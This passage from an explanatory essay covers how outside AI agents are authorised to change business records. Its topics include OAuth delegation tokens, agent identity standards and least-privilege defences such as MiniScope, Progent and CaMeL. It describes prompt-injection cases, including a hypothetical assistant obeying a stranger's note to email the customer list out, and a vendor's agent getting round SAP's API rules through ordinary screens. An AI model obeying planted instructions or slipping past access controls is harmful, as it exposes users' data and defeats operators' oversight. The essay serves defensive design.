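Competition authorities haven't settled the matter. Germany's cartel office opened a preliminary inquiry into SAP after a complaint from Celonis, a competitor, and closed it in July 2026. Crofts (2026), in *SAP sees German watchdog drop probe into data-access terms*, reports that the office found no evidence of SAP unlawfully restricting rivals' access to customer data, but will keep watching the market. SAP's *Statement on the Decision of the German Federal Cartel Office* welcomes this as confirmation that customers can extract their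 data and use it elsewhere. Whether an outside agent may change records inside SAP is a different question. *ECCO should scrutinise SAP*, from CISPE, an association of European cloud providers, argues that shutting out other companies' agents may breach the EU's Data Act, which is meant to make switching between providers easier.

### Defined actions at Salesforce and ServiceNow

Two of SAP's competitors have opened their software much further. Salesforce, which sells customer-management software, announced Headless 360 in April 2026. Techzine reports that Headless 360 makes the platform's data, workflows and actions available through APIs, MCP tools or typed commands, and that it includes more than 60 new MCP tools that work with outside agents. ServiceNow, whose software handles internal requests and approvals, followed in May with Action Fabric, which opens its existing workflows, approval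 chains and business rules to any agent.

These companies also give an operator's consent, but they give it in advance by deciding which actions exist and what each one does, instead of asking every agent to go through the company's own assistant.

The design of those actions greatly affects what an agent can get wrong. With raw write access, Dana's assistant could change any field it has permission to edit. To merge two records, it might make separate calls to copy the phone number across, move the order history and delete the second record. If it skipped moving the order history, the software would still accept the deletion.

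With a fixed workflow, the assistant would make one call that names the two records, and the operator's code would do the rest. That code could block merges of customers with different dates of birth, keep both phone numbers and save the originals for a month. It runs the same way each time, so the operator can test it beforehand. But the assistant still chooses which records to name, so the workflow may merge records that belong to two different people, such as a father and son.

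Headless 360 also lets agents act outside carefully designed workflows. Techzine notes that an agent can use it to create a record directly, so its safety depends on which actions a customer switches on. Huxiu's *企业AI智能体管理分裂* (2026), a reposted Chinese business column, puts Salesforce's charge at about $0.10 per action and says ServiceNow also charges by the action. CustomerThink points out that Salesforce also restricted access last year, when it stopped some outside AI tools from indexing messages in Slack, its workplace chat service.

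A Salesforce demonstration at a conference this autumn also showed how hard a rule like SAP's is to apply. Salesforce's agent entered suppliers into SAP on its own. According to Monitor's *Bitka za uporabniško izkušnjo se seli na področje umetne inteligence* (2026), a Slovenian news report, Salesforce said this broke no rule because the agent used SAP's ordinary screens through service accounts and never called the protected APIs. Some experts thought this approach plainly violated the spirit of the policy, while others called it a grey area.

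### The administrator's consent

A service account is a login that a customer organisation sets up for a program, so the organisation is a third party whose consent matters. It normally acts through an administrator, who manages everyone's accounts and settings.

An administrator can examine an outside application once, decide which permissions it may have, and choose which employees may connect it. SAP's MCP Gateway supports this kind of control by requiring each agent to register and subscribe before it gets credentials. At Dana's company, the administrator could give her assistant the merge tool and withhold the one that exports customer lists.

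An employee can often bypass all this by clicking "Allow". OAuth shows its consent page to whoever is logged in, and the operator's software then determines whether that person's agreement is enough. Microsoft's and Google's workplace products, among others, let administrators choose whether employees may connect outside applications themselves or must ask first. If the setting allows it, Dana clicks once and the assistant receives a token. Every check on the operator's server succeeds, since the user is real and the token is valid. Her employer has agreed only by leaving the setting unchanged. The assistant can often renew its access without asking her again.

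Operators could require an administrator's approval by default for any permission to write. This would cause delays, and some employees would avoid them by letting an agent control their browser, where no consent page appears. An administrator with fifty requests waiting may also approve them without much thought. Even a careful administrator can't tell whether the assistant will handle the Ortegas correctly, because the approval covers an application and its tools and usually comes long before Dana thinks of a particular task.

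### What would show that endorsed routes are safer

SAP's published evidence is mostly about load and cost. Majumdar compares two ways of asking an SAP system for an employee's manager and peers. A standard MCP connection used 565,000 tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes and customers pay for) and cost $1.70. A connection with more business context used 80,000 tokens and cost $0.24. However, the task only read data, and Majumdar doesn't report how often either method got the answer wrong. Majumdar also cites an attack that compromised hundreds of software packages. Some of them belonged to SAP's own ecosystem, so the example doesn't show that the danger comes mainly from outsiders.

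In a better test, researchers would have one outside agent make the same thousand changes in a copy of a customer's system by each of four routes: Joule, the MCP Gateway, a customer's own MCP server, and direct API calls. They would count the wrong changes, the changes outside the task, and the times the agent obeyed an instruction planted in a record, and check how many of the mistakes SAP could undo. Joule should do the same work on its own, because it too chooses steps as it goes. If Joule made as many errors as the outside agent did with direct access, SAP would have little safety reason to treat the two differently. If the other routes reduced errors mainly because their tools were better described, SAP could publish those descriptions for everyone.

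The gateway's sign-in checks, rate limits and logs should help with load and security, but they can't detect whether the agent has picked the right supplier. Joule has more context, but it acts on the information the outside agent sends. A misleading record could cause that agent to send Joule a clear, well-formed request for the wrong change.

The gateway has also had little real use. ASUG reported in July that about 20 customers had tried it before its release and none had yet gone live on the released version. SAP itself is cautious about agents. Jing (2026), in *SAP says human-in-the-loop review is key to moving enterprise AI agents*, reports the company's view that many AI applications reach about 80% accuracy in early trials, but core business processes need far higher reliability and human oversight.

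As more companies connect agents, operators could compare how often each route leads to a damaging change in live systems. They would first have to know which changes agents had made, but CustomerThink doubts that SAP can reliably tell an agent's traffic from a person's.

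## The view that an agent needs its own identity and a delegated credential

Many of the engineers who write login standards think outside agents should prove, with each request, which agent is sending it and for whom. They think Dana's assistant should have its own name and a limited share of her rights, both visible to the software, because it is neither Dana nor an ordinary application like the newsletter program. If every request carried this proof, an operator could count the damaging changes that agents make.

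NIST's August 2026 post *Back to the Future* treats giving an agent someone's login as a form of password sharing. NIST wants agents to have their own identifiers and credentials, tied to the identity of whoever operates them. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) lists this as its first principle for companies that use agents.

The idea has wide industry support. The Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026) reviews submissions to a separate NIST inquiry and lists Okta, Twilio, GoDaddy, Cloudflare, Ericsson and the OpenID Foundation as supporters. Some of these companies sell identity or security services and would gain if every agent needed a credential, which makes their support weaker evidence for the idea.

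### Three credentials

South and colleagues worked out one of the more detailed versions. They build on OpenID Connect, an extension of OAuth that lets a service confirm who a user is. A company such as Google, or an employer's own login system, acts as the OpenID provider and vouches for the user. The framework has three tokens:

- The user's ID token describes Dana. It is the same token that an OpenID provider issues when she logs in anywhere.
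- The agent-ID token describes the assistant. It can hold just a unique identifier, or also the system's documentation, its known limitations and its links to other AI systems.
- The delegation token authorizes this assistant to act for Dana, who signs it digitally. It contains a reference to each of the other two tokens, such as a hash (a short digital fingerprint), along with an expiry time or an address for checking whether she has revoked it. It can also carry limits and a summary of the task.

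The fingerprints stop anyone from attaching Dana's delegation to a different agent, because the agent's ID token would no longer match. Dana might notice little of this if the agent provider registers the assistant in the background when she first sets it up, as South and colleagues suggest. They object to the cruder method of having the provider write the user's name or permissions into the user-agent string, because the operator can't verify them.

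Proponents' best argument for describing the agent, as well as naming it, is a medical example. A doctor's AI agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's own credentials, which give it access to every record, including a video assessment. The agent can only process text, so it produces a diagnosis without the video and adds a standard caveat, which the doctor overlooks. If the portal had received a description of this limitation, it could have flagged the video for human review. But this safeguard depends on the agent's provider describing it honestly, because a valid signature doesn't prove that the description is true.

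South and colleagues also admit that the framework has drawbacks. Dana may have to sign in separately for each service that the assistant uses. Her OpenID provider can see which services the assistant visits, and could build a detailed profile of her from that. They discuss verifiable credentials as an alternative. The assistant could present these without going through a central provider each time, and they can reveal only the facts a service needs. But OpenID Connect already has well-tested ways to renew and revoke tokens, so they expect most systems to combine the two.

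### Delegation and impersonation in a token

Many access tokens are JSON Web Tokens, short lists of named fields that the authorization server signs so that nobody can alter them unnoticed. If the assistant impersonates Dana, its token might contain this:

```json
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "customer-records",
  "scope": "contacts.edit email.send"
}
```

With delegation, the token has one more field:

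```json
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "customer-records",
  "scope": "contacts.edit email.send",
  "act": { "sub": "assistant-7" }
}
```

The "sub" field (for "subject") names the person whose rights apply, "aud" (for "audience") names the service that should accept the token, and "act" names the actor. The operator can now tell a merge by the assistant from one Dana made by hand, as long as the operator's software reads the "act" field and logs it.

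A token with an "act" field permits the same edits as one without it, so the operator has to write a separate rule if it wants to treat the assistant differently.

Many tokens already name the application that requested them, which gives the operator some of this information, but one application can host several agents. South says in the OpenID Foundation paper that the identifier an application receives when it registers with an MCP server is not a robust identity for the agent inside it. There is also no settled definition of a single agent. "assistant-7" could mean the product, Dana's copy of it, or a single run. NIST asks in its concept paper whether the information attached to an agent's identity should stay the same or change with each task.

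### Dana's delegation, step by step

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains OAuth, published a standard for swapping one token for another in 2020. It is called RFC 8693, and its title is *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*. With it, Dana's delegation could go as follows:

1. Dana logs in to the operator's authorization server and sees a page that names the assistant and the permissions it wants. She agrees, and the assistant's application receives a token that represents her. This is the subject token.
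2. The assistant has a token of its own, which proves that it is assistant-7. This is the actor token.
3. The application sends both tokens to the authorization server and asks for a new one. It names the audience, here the customer-records service, and the scope. For the merging it asks only for "contacts.edit" and leaves the email permission for later.
4. The server checks that both tokens are valid, that this assistant may act for Dana, and that the requested scope lies within what she approved. A field called "may_act" in Dana's token can name the parties allowed to act for her.
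5. The server issues a token with Dana in "sub" and the assistant in "act", valid for perhaps an hour.
6. The assistant attaches the token to each call. The customer-records service checks the signature, the expiry time, the audience and the scope, and then whether Dana herself may edit the record in question.

RFC 8693 makes the actor token optional. An application that leaves it out can receive an impersonation token, so an operator that supports the standard doesn't automatically get delegation.

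The standard also leaves the first step largely open. Senarath (2025) argues in *OAuth 2.0 Extension*, a draft submitted to the IETF, that token exchange has no built-in way to ask a user whether she accepts a particular agent. The draft adds the agent's name to the request that opens the consent page. If Dana agrees, the authorization server issues a one-time code tied to her, the application and that agent. The server refuses the code unless the token presented with it belongs to the same agent, so the application can't get her consent for assistant-7 and then use it for a different agent.

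However, under the draft the server "may" display a consent page but doesn't have to, which is surprisingly weak for a proposal about explicit consent. Clicking "Approve" on such a page is also weaker evidence of the user's consent than it used to be because, as Chen and colleagues point out, an agent can click it itself. They recommend a confirmation on the user's phone or a fingerprint scan.

Suppose Dana notices a bad merge halfway through and withdraws her permission. Senarath lists other events that could trigger revocation, such as her employer disabling her account or someone disabling the assistant's identity. The revocation may not reach the service in time. If the service checks only the token's signature and expiry time, a token with 40 minutes left will keep working for 40 minutes, which is enough time for 400 merges. The service could check the token with the authorization server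 before every call, but this slows each call and makes the service depend on another system being available.

OAuth's standard revocation method also handles one token at a time. Chen and colleagues found no standard way to cancel everything connected with one task, user or application. South describes the Shared Signals Framework, which lets companies notify each other of revocations almost immediately. South also suggests limiting how many operations a credential allows, which seems well suited to Dana's problem. If she expects about 50 duplicates, a token limited to 60 merges would cap the damage however late the revocation arrived.

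### When one agent hires another

The assistant might pass the emails to a specialised writing agent from another company. It would exchange its token for one that names the new agent as the actor and moves the assistant one level down:

```json
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "aud": "customer-records",
  "scope": "email.send",
  "act": {
    "sub": "mail-writer",
    "act": { "sub": "assistant-7" }
  }
}
```

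The outermost "act" names the current actor, and each nested one names an earlier actor. Dana remains the subject throughout. Under RFC 8693, the service bases its decision on the current actor and the token's top-level fields and treats the earlier actors as background information.

The new token allows less than the old one. The usual rule is that each step can narrow the authority but never widen it, so the writing agent should get only those permissions that meet all four conditions:

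*Dana holds them ∩ Dana approved them ∩ the assistant holds them ∩ the writing agent asks for them*

If the writing agent asks to send email and export contacts, it gets only the email permission, because Dana never approved an export. The authorization server has to enforce this limit each time it issues a token, because the token's format doesn't guarantee it. Chen and colleagues note that a company receiving such a token can't check that every step narrowed the authority, and has to trust the server that issued it. RFC 8693 defines how to record the chain of delegation, but they found no standard for making the chain verifiable.

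Other token designs put the narrowing into the mathematics. One of these, called macaroons, lets the assistant add a restriction without contacting any server. The issuer starts with a secret key *K* and computes a signature for the token. Each restriction *r* then produces a new signature from the old one:

*s*₀ = HMAC(*K*, token identifier)

*s*₁ = HMAC(*s*₀, *r*₁)

*s*₂ = HMAC(*s*₁, *r*₂)

HMAC is a calculation that is impractical to reverse. The assistant passes on only the restrictions and the latest signature. The writing agent could add a third restriction, such as "before 6 p.m.", but it can't remove the second, because that would require *s*₁, which it never received. A service that knows *K* can repeat the calculation and confirm that the restrictions are intact.

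Tokens made without contacting a server are slower to revoke because, as South explains, there is no clear, immediate way to tell everyone further down a chain that the original permission has ended. Token exchange adds a delay at each step but keeps control central.

Neither design easily enforces a limit that several agents share. Chen and colleagues describe a travel assistant with a budget of 100 units, which hires one agent to book flights and another to book hotels. Each booking may be within its agent's authority even though the total exceeds the budget. Similarly, if Dana's assistant hired two writing agents and let each send up to 50 emails, neither could detect when they had passed a shared limit of 60. No standard lets separately run services keep a shared count.

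The "sub" field also identifies only one person. If Dana's sales team shared the assistant in a group chat, a colleague who is allowed to edit only 50 records could ask it to merge some of Dana's records. South found no widely used protocol for agents that serve several people with different permissions.

### Requests finer than a scope

A scope such as "contacts.edit" is a short label with no room for details. RFC 9396, which the IETF published in 2023 as *OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests*, lets an application describe the access it wants in a structured form. Dana's assistant might send this:

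```json
{
  "type": "contact_merge",
  "actions": ["merge"],
  "account_owner": "dana",
  "max_merges": 60
}
```

The authorization server can turn this into a sentence on the consent page, such as "Merge up to 60 duplicate contacts among your own customers". If Dana agrees, the service receives these details with the token or looks them up. It can then refuse a sixty-first merge or any merge outside her 400 customers, both of which an "edit contacts" scope would have allowed.

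RFC 9396 standardises the format but leaves most of the vocabulary to each operator. The operator has to invent the "contact_merge" type, decide what "max_merges" means and write the code that counts merges. If another company's customer software uses different terms, the agent provider has to learn those too. If the service's code checks only scopes, the extra details have no effect.

Another problem is that the application has to know the values when it makes a request, which is why Chen and colleagues call these requests static. The assistant can't list the pairs it wants to merge before it has read the records. Chen and colleagues suggest that users could first approve outer bounds, and the authorization server could then check each specific request against them as the work goes on.

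Someone also has to specify the agent's limits in detail, and few sales managers will want to do that in JSON. South and colleagues propose that Dana describe the limits in ordinary language, a language model translate them into structured rules, and Dana review the result. The rules should mainly limit which records and tools the agent can reach, because ordinary software can enforce such limits reliably. An enforceable rule for a task such as "tidy up my contacts" is much harder to write.

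A rule about resources holds even if someone tricks the assistant. An instruction hidden in the comments box could lead the model to try to edit a colleague's customer record, but the service would reject the change. The translation is less safe. South and colleagues warn that Dana may overlook a subtle mistake in it, and that an attacker who can influence the model at that stage might get it to write a broader rule than she intended.

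### Vouching for an agent from another company

These methods work best when one organisation controls both the agent and the software, because the same administrators can issue the agent's credential, set the rules and check the logs. SPIFFE, a well-known system for identifying programs, confirms what a program is by inspecting the machines it runs on, but the operator of Dana's software can't inspect the agent provider's machines.

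So someone has to vouch for assistant-7. MCP initially let any application register itself and receive an identifier automatically. South calls this a critical security flaw, because nothing links the registration to a real developer or company, and a server can fill up with anonymous clients. In a newer method, the agent provider publishes a description of its application at a web address it controls and uses that address as the identifier. The operator then at least knows which domain is behind the request. According to Chen and colleagues, the standard descriptions still lack fields for details an operator would want, such as how much the agent does without supervision.

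Checking an agent's identity and authority is harder when two companies have never dealt with each other. Chen and colleagues give the example of a manufacturer's purchasing agent that contacts a new supplier. The supplier needs to know which company runs the agent, which employee it acts for, whether it may place this order, and whether anyone has withdrawn that authority. The main IETF proposal for carrying identity from one company's system to another's assumes that the two have already agreed to trust each other and exchanged keys. A large operator could make such arrangements with a few big agent providers, but small providers might find them hard to get.

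An agent that controls Dana's browser bypasses this system because it never requests a token. A proposal called Web Bot Auth would partly close this gap by having the agent's company sign each web request with a cryptographic key. South likens it to a passport. A website could recognise a well-behaved agent and let it through while blocking anonymous bots. But the signature identifies only the company that runs the agent, not Dana or what she has permitted.

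NIST acknowledges that businesses have little control over agents that consumers bring. It says in its post that efforts to issue agents with credentials bound to a user's identity are at an early stage, and that people will keep sharing their logins until the secure method is easier. That seems right, since giving an assistant a logged-in browser takes one click, while registering it properly can take much more effort.

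### Where the standards stand

MCP had no authentication in its first version. Its current rules build on OAuth but remain optional, and they cover only the connection between the agent and the MCP server. If that server has to log in to another system, it does so separately. South reported in October 2025 that this second login often relied on custom solutions. A company that connects agents to SAP through its own MCP server could easily lose the agent's identity there, because SAP would see only the server's account unless the company passed the agent's identity on.

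At the IETF, the general-purpose tools are further along than the ones designed for agents. By August 2026, the OAuth working group had adopted a draft on carrying identity between companies, then in its seventeenth revision, and another on transaction tokens, in its eleventh. Transaction tokens pass a user's details through a chain of services inside one trusted system. The proposals about agents were mostly drafts by individuals, which anyone may submit. The May 2025 version of Senarath's draft expired that November, as all such drafts do after six months unless replaced. The paper by Chen and colleagues is also an individual draft, and it describes problems without proposing solutions. An operator that wants delegation today can use RFC 8693 and RFC 9396, but it must settle many of the details with each agent provider.

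NIST's project has moved slowly too. Its February 2026 concept paper, by Booth and colleagues, left external agents from untrusted sources out of the first phase, though later phases could cover public-facing agents or those that belong to individuals. Dana's assistant doesn't fit neatly into these categories, because it works on enterprise data but her employer controls neither the assistant nor the software it changes.

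The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the programme entry for his talk scheduled for November. The OpenID Foundation has urged NIST to steer organisations towards emerging standards without imposing prescriptive rules. Its *OIDF responds to NIST on AI agent security* warns that teams will cut corners if the requirements are too burdensome.

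NIST has since published supporting material. In September, NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting access tokens from misuse, which apply to people and ordinary programs as well as agents. In October, it published a post on design principles (Booth (2026), *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*). The project itself was still at the planning stage in November, so there is no NIST guide specifically for outside agents yet. NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, the web page of the NIST centre in charge, summarises the comments and says that feedback will inform a draft project description. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", which the page now uses in place of "AI".)

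### An identified agent can still change every record

Suppose Dana has consented, the token names her and assistant-7, the operator trusts the agent provider, and the scope is "contacts.edit". The assistant then misreads her request and starts merging contacts across the whole company. Every check succeeds, because Dana may edit all 12,000 records and the scope covers contacts in general. The operator can trace the damage to assistant-7 acting for Dana, but the checks don't prevent it.

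One reader commenting on NIST's August post objected: "Permissions control the reach but not what the agent does with the permission." NIST concedes much of this in the post, which warns that agents with broad access may delete entire datasets, and that even a strictly limited agent may find stray credentials and use them to get more access.

Supporters of agent identity reply that finer control depends on it. An operator that can't distinguish the assistant from Dana has to give both the same rights. An operator that can tell them apart could let Dana keep her access to 12,000 records and restrict the assistant to her 400 customers. It could also slow the assistant down without slowing her, or shut it off without locking her out. With that ability, the academic database could have blocked the researcher's agent without banning him. Chen and colleagues want operators to identify agents by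 something the caller can't choose for itself, since an agent that could pass as Dana would escape every rule written for agents.

The reply is convincing for limits that treat an agent differently from its user, but other protections don't need identity. The operator could keep old versions of every record, or require confirmation before anyone deletes 400 contacts, without knowing whether a person or a program is making the change. Those measures would also work against the browser agent that never identified itself, so an operator has little reason to delay them until the identity standards are finished.

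Identity also doesn't help the assistant choose correctly among the records it is allowed to change. A token restricted to Dana's 400 customers would still let it merge the two Ortegas. To prevent that, someone or something would have to check the merge before the software carried it out.

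## The view that each action must be limited, whoever the agent is

Many security researchers assume that a stranger's text will eventually mislead Dana's assistant, or that the assistant will make a mistake on its own. They therefore want a check outside the model to apply fixed rules to each change before the software makes it. They consider the action an agent is attempting more important than the agent's identity.

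Ibrahim and Li (2026) argue in *Overlaying Governance* that warnings in a prompt can't reliably prevent prompt injection once an agent has powerful tools. They want deterministic limits, meaning that the same request in the same circumstances always gets the same answer. Developers have made newer models better at resisting hostile text, but an attacker who fails can reword the text and try again. A rule that forbids exports applies however the text is worded.

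### Hardy's compiler

The problem is older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 article by the programmer Norm Hardy, describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can execute, and name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics about its own use, so Tymshare had let it write to any file in the compiler's home directory, which also held the company's billing records.

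One customer entered the name of the billing file as the place for the debugging output. The operating system allowed the compiler to open that file because the compiler had permission, and the debugging output overwrote the bills.

The customer had no right to change the billing file, but the compiler did, and its request didn't show whose right it was using. Nobody had stolen a password or tampered with the compiler. Hardy's remedy was the capability, a kind of key that identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A customer would give the compiler a key to the output file, and nobody could give it a key to the billing file without already having one.

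Dana's assistant is in the compiler's position. It is allowed to read her customers' records and send email from her account, and a stranger is not. If the assistant obeys a note that a stranger left in the comments box and emails out the customer list, the email system receives a valid request from Dana's account, much as the operating system received a valid request from the compiler.

An agent is harder to protect than the compiler was. Hardy's customer had one place to enter a file name, and Tymshare could have checked that entry, but an agent might take an instruction from any text it reads. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes prompt injection as untrusted content borrowing the user's authority. It notes that an agent needs permission to read a mailbox, and that attackers can leave instructions there. It concludes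 that the system should decide at each call what is allowed, instead of relying on broad trust granted at the start.

### The smallest set of permissions for a plan

One approach is to give the agent only the permissions its plan needs. Agents don't reliably limit themselves this way. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites tests with 544 scenarios, in which 6 of 11 agents chose a more powerful tool than necessary in over 30% of cases.

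Zhu, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *MiniScope*, leave the choice to a conventional program. MiniScope sits between the agent and the services it uses. It starts from each service's documentation, which lists the functions that each OAuth scope permits. If one scope permits everything that another does, MiniScope treats the first as broader. It ignores the scopes' names, which can mislead. In Google Calendar, a scope for reading events sounds broader than one for reading only the events a user owns, but it permits fewer functions.

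Suppose Dana's software has these scopes:

| Scope | What it permits | Number of functions |
|---|---|---|
| contacts.read | Finding and reading contacts | 4 |
| contacts.merge | The same, plus merging | 5 |
| contacts.full | The same, plus editing, deleting, exporting and more | 15 |
| email.send | Drafting and sending email | 2 |

The assistant submits a plan to find duplicates, merge them and email the customers. MiniScope gives each scope *s* a cost, which is the number of functions it permits, and a variable *x*ₛ, which is 1 if the agent gets that scope and 0 if not. It then solves this problem:

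minimise the sum of cost(*s*) × *x*ₛ, so that at least one granted scope permits each call in the plan

The pair contacts.merge and email.send scores 7, and the pair contacts.full and email.send scores 17, so MiniScope chooses the first for its lower score. It asks Dana to approve any scope in that pair she hasn't already granted, and then refuses any call outside the pair. If the assistant follows a hostile note and adds a deletion to its plan, the new plan needs contacts.full, so Dana would see a request for permission to delete contacts, which should surprise her.

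Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom. A language model generated the users' requests because few real ones are public. The researchers compared MiniScope's choices with those of language models that had the same information about scopes. In tasks that involved several applications, GPT-5's choices permitted 12% more functions than MiniScope's on average, and those of Qwen 3, an open model, permitted more than twice as many.

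MiniScope added little delay. In the tasks that involved several applications, it raised the average time from 4.91 to 5.23 seconds, not counting the time users take to answer prompts. When GPT-5 chose the permissions instead, the average was 20.5 seconds, and each request cost about six cents more.

The researchers also used MiniScope to examine the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to other services, and found six that requested more permissions than they needed. For example, ChatGPT's Gmail connector offered only functions for reading mail, but its permissions also allowed it to change and delete mail. This is useful evidence because the excess came from ordinary product decisions, not an attack.

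However, Zhu and colleagues don't report how many attacks MiniScope stops. They guarantee only that no call exceeds the permissions the user has granted. If the user has granted the email.send scope, which covers every address, MiniScope wouldn't block an injected instruction to email a thief.

Which set of permissions is "smallest" also depends on how size is measured. Counting functions treats a deletion as no worse than a search, although developers can use a different cost model. There may also be no single smallest set. Suppose the assistant could look up phone numbers with permission to read either customers' order histories or their support messages. Either permission is enough, and neither includes the other. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that MiniScope uses the cost model to choose in such cases and does not discuss whether the answer is unique.

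### Rules on each call and its arguments

A check can stop the email to the thief only if it examines the call's arguments, which are the values the agent fills in, such as the recipient. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audits common frameworks for building agents and reports that, by default, they control which tools an agent can use but don't authorize each call, so developers can't assume this check is in place.

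*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) proposes rules that cover both. A rule might allow the assistant to send email only if the recipient is j.ortega@example.com. Progent blocks any call that matches no rule and returns an error message, so the agent can continue with the rest of its task. Rules that forbid something take precedence over rules that allow it.

Few users would write such rules, so Progent has a language model draft them from the user's request before the agent reads any outside data. As the agent learns more, the model may propose changes to the rules, and hostile text in the data the agent has read could influence those proposals.

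Progent handles this by comparing the old and new rules mathematically. Let *A*(*P*) be the set of all calls that the current rules *P* allow, and *A*(*P*′) the set that the proposed rules allow. Progent accepts the change automatically only if

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

which means that the new rules allow nothing that the old ones did not. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, looks for a call that would break this condition. If the rules allow merges of Dana's records and the model proposes limiting them to her customers in Leeds, the solver finds no such call and the change takes effect. If the model proposes allowing merges of anyone's records, the solver finds one, and the change needs approval.

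Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does banking, travel, messaging and office tasks while reading data that contains hostile instructions. An agent running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, carried out the attacker's task in 39.9% of cases without protection and 1.0% with Progent. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks with Progent as without it. The paper gives no figure for the time or money Progent requires, although Progent makes at least one extra call to a language model after each tool call.

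These tests approved every expansion of the rules automatically, to imitate a careless user, so most of the protection came from the rules. The first draft of the rules alone reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Only 6% of proposed changes would have needed approval. When a person reviewed the rules and every expansion, no attacks succeeded, but the researchers assumed the reviewer would recognise a malicious address.

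This method is weakest against attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resemble those of legitimate tools and seem relevant to the task. Such tools caused most of the failures on ASB. Shi and colleagues think people would struggle with them too, unless they knew beforehand which tools to trust. They also tried three kinds of attack designed to trick the model that updates the rules. These raised the attack success rate only slightly, which is encouraging, but a determined attacker could try many more.

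### A policy for Dana's duplicates

Dana wants her assistant to merge only records she owns, at most 50 in one run. It should not delete or export anything, and it may email only addresses already on the merged record. In plain pseudocode, the policy could look like this:

```
at the start of the run:
    merges = 0
    known_addresses = {}

before each call:

    delete_contact, export_contacts:
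        refuse

    read_contact(record):
        allow if owner(record) is dana

    merge_contacts(keep, archive):
        allow if owner(keep) is dana
             and owner(archive) is dana
             and merges < 50
        if allowed:
            merges = merges + 1
            known_addresses[keep] = all addresses on either record

    send_email(to, about):
        allow if about is in known_addresses
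             and to is in known_addresses[about]

    anything else:
        refuse
```

The merge function here archives the record it doesn't keep. If it permanently erased that record, the ban on deletion would mean little.

Suppose the assistant has already made 12 merges and now asks to combine records 1041 and 1187, which both describe a customer called Ruth Adler. The check looks up both records in the operator's database and finds that Dana owns them. Since 12 is less than 50, it allows the merge, raises the count to 13 and stores the two email addresses it finds. The assistant may now write to Ruth Adler at either address.

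The assistant then reads record 1203, where a stranger has left a note telling AI assistants to email the customer list to audit@example.net. The assistant obeys and calls send_email with that address, naming record 1041 as the reason for the message. The check rejects the call because audit@example.net isn't one of the addresses stored for record 1041, which works even if the note isn't recognised as an attack.

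The policy has gaps. It restricts who receives an email but not what the email contains, so the assistant could send Ruth Adler another customer's phone number. The operator could close that gap by allowing only a fixed message with a few blanks. The policy also permits merging the records for J. Ortega and Juan Ortega, because Dana owns both and the assistant hasn't reached its limit.

The check must run outside the assistant, so that hostile text can't make the model skip it. The operator's server is a good place for it, since the server stores each record's owner and can count the merges. If the assistant kept the count, or could start new runs without restriction, it could get around the limit of 50.

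If the operator applied this whole policy to an agent in Dana's browser, it would also stop Dana from deleting a contact by hand. To limit an agent to one task, the operator needs a way to tell which requests belong to that task, such as a separate token. This view therefore still depends on some of the identification required under the previous view.

### Labels that follow the data

Dana's policy works because the check can look up the permitted addresses, but some tasks have no such list. Suppose Dana asks her assistant to send each merged customer's account summary to whichever colleague the customer names in the notes. The assistant then has to take the recipient from text that outsiders may have written.

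Information-flow control deals with this by recording where each piece of data came from and restricting how the agent may use it. Debenedetti and colleagues describe one such system, CaMeL, in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). CaMeL divides the work between two language models. One sees the user's request but none of the outside data, and writes a short program for the task. The other reads the outside data and extracts values from it, but can't call any tools. For Dana's original request, the program might be:

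```
for a, b in find_duplicates(owner="dana"):
    if same_person(a, b):
        kept = merge_contacts(a, b)
        send_email(to=kept.email, body=notice)
```

A note in a customer record can't add a line to this program, because the model that wrote the program never received the note. The recipient always comes from the merged record's email field. A special interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source and who may receive it. If an email address came from the public contact form, its label would show this, and a rule could stop the assistant from sending to it until Dana confirmed the address.

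CaMeL prevents outside text from choosing the steps, but that text can still affect the answers on which the steps depend. In this program, the second model decides whether two records describe the same person. A note saying "I also go by Juan" could lead it to wrongly answer yes. The program would then merge the Ortegas by mistake, but the customer list would not be stolen.

On AgentDojo, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for an agent without protection. It also used nearly three times as many tokens in a typical task. The protection seems to prevent some useful work, since some tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something.

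Shi and colleagues object that CaMeL requires changes to the agent's internal design, whereas Progent can sit between an existing agent and its tools. They also note that FIDES, a similar system, needs someone to assign labels to data sources in advance. Labeling is easier in customer software because it often records which fields came from a public form. But if an employee pastes a customer's email into the notes field, the software may label the customer's words as the employee's own.

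### An intermediary that keeps the credential

An agent can bypass all the checks described so far if it can take its credential and call the software by another route. An attacker may also obtain an access token or long-lived key that the agent can read. *SUDP* (Yu, Geng and colleagues, 2026) cites an audit of 17,022 add-on skills for agents, which found exploitable and lasting credential leaks in 520 of them.

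MiniScope already keeps users' credentials away from the agent and attaches them to each call after checking it. SUDP, the Secret-Use Delegation Protocol, goes further by tying each use of a credential to a description that the user has approved. The credential stays with an intermediary that Yu and colleagues call the custodian. Dana's merge would proceed like this:

1. The assistant asks to merge records 1041 and 1187. It sends a reference to Dana's credential, which is useless on its own.
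2. The custodian puts the request into a standard form that covers the action, the records, the expiry time and the number of permitted uses. It adds a random number that works only once.
3. Dana's phone or computer shows her the request. If she approves, perhaps with a fingerprint, her device signs it and releases a key that unlocks the stored credential.
4. The custodian checks the signature, unlocks the credential, performs the merge and returns only the result to the assistant.

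The device signs a fingerprint of the request *o* and the random number *r*:

*β* = H(label ∥ *r* ∥ H(*o*))

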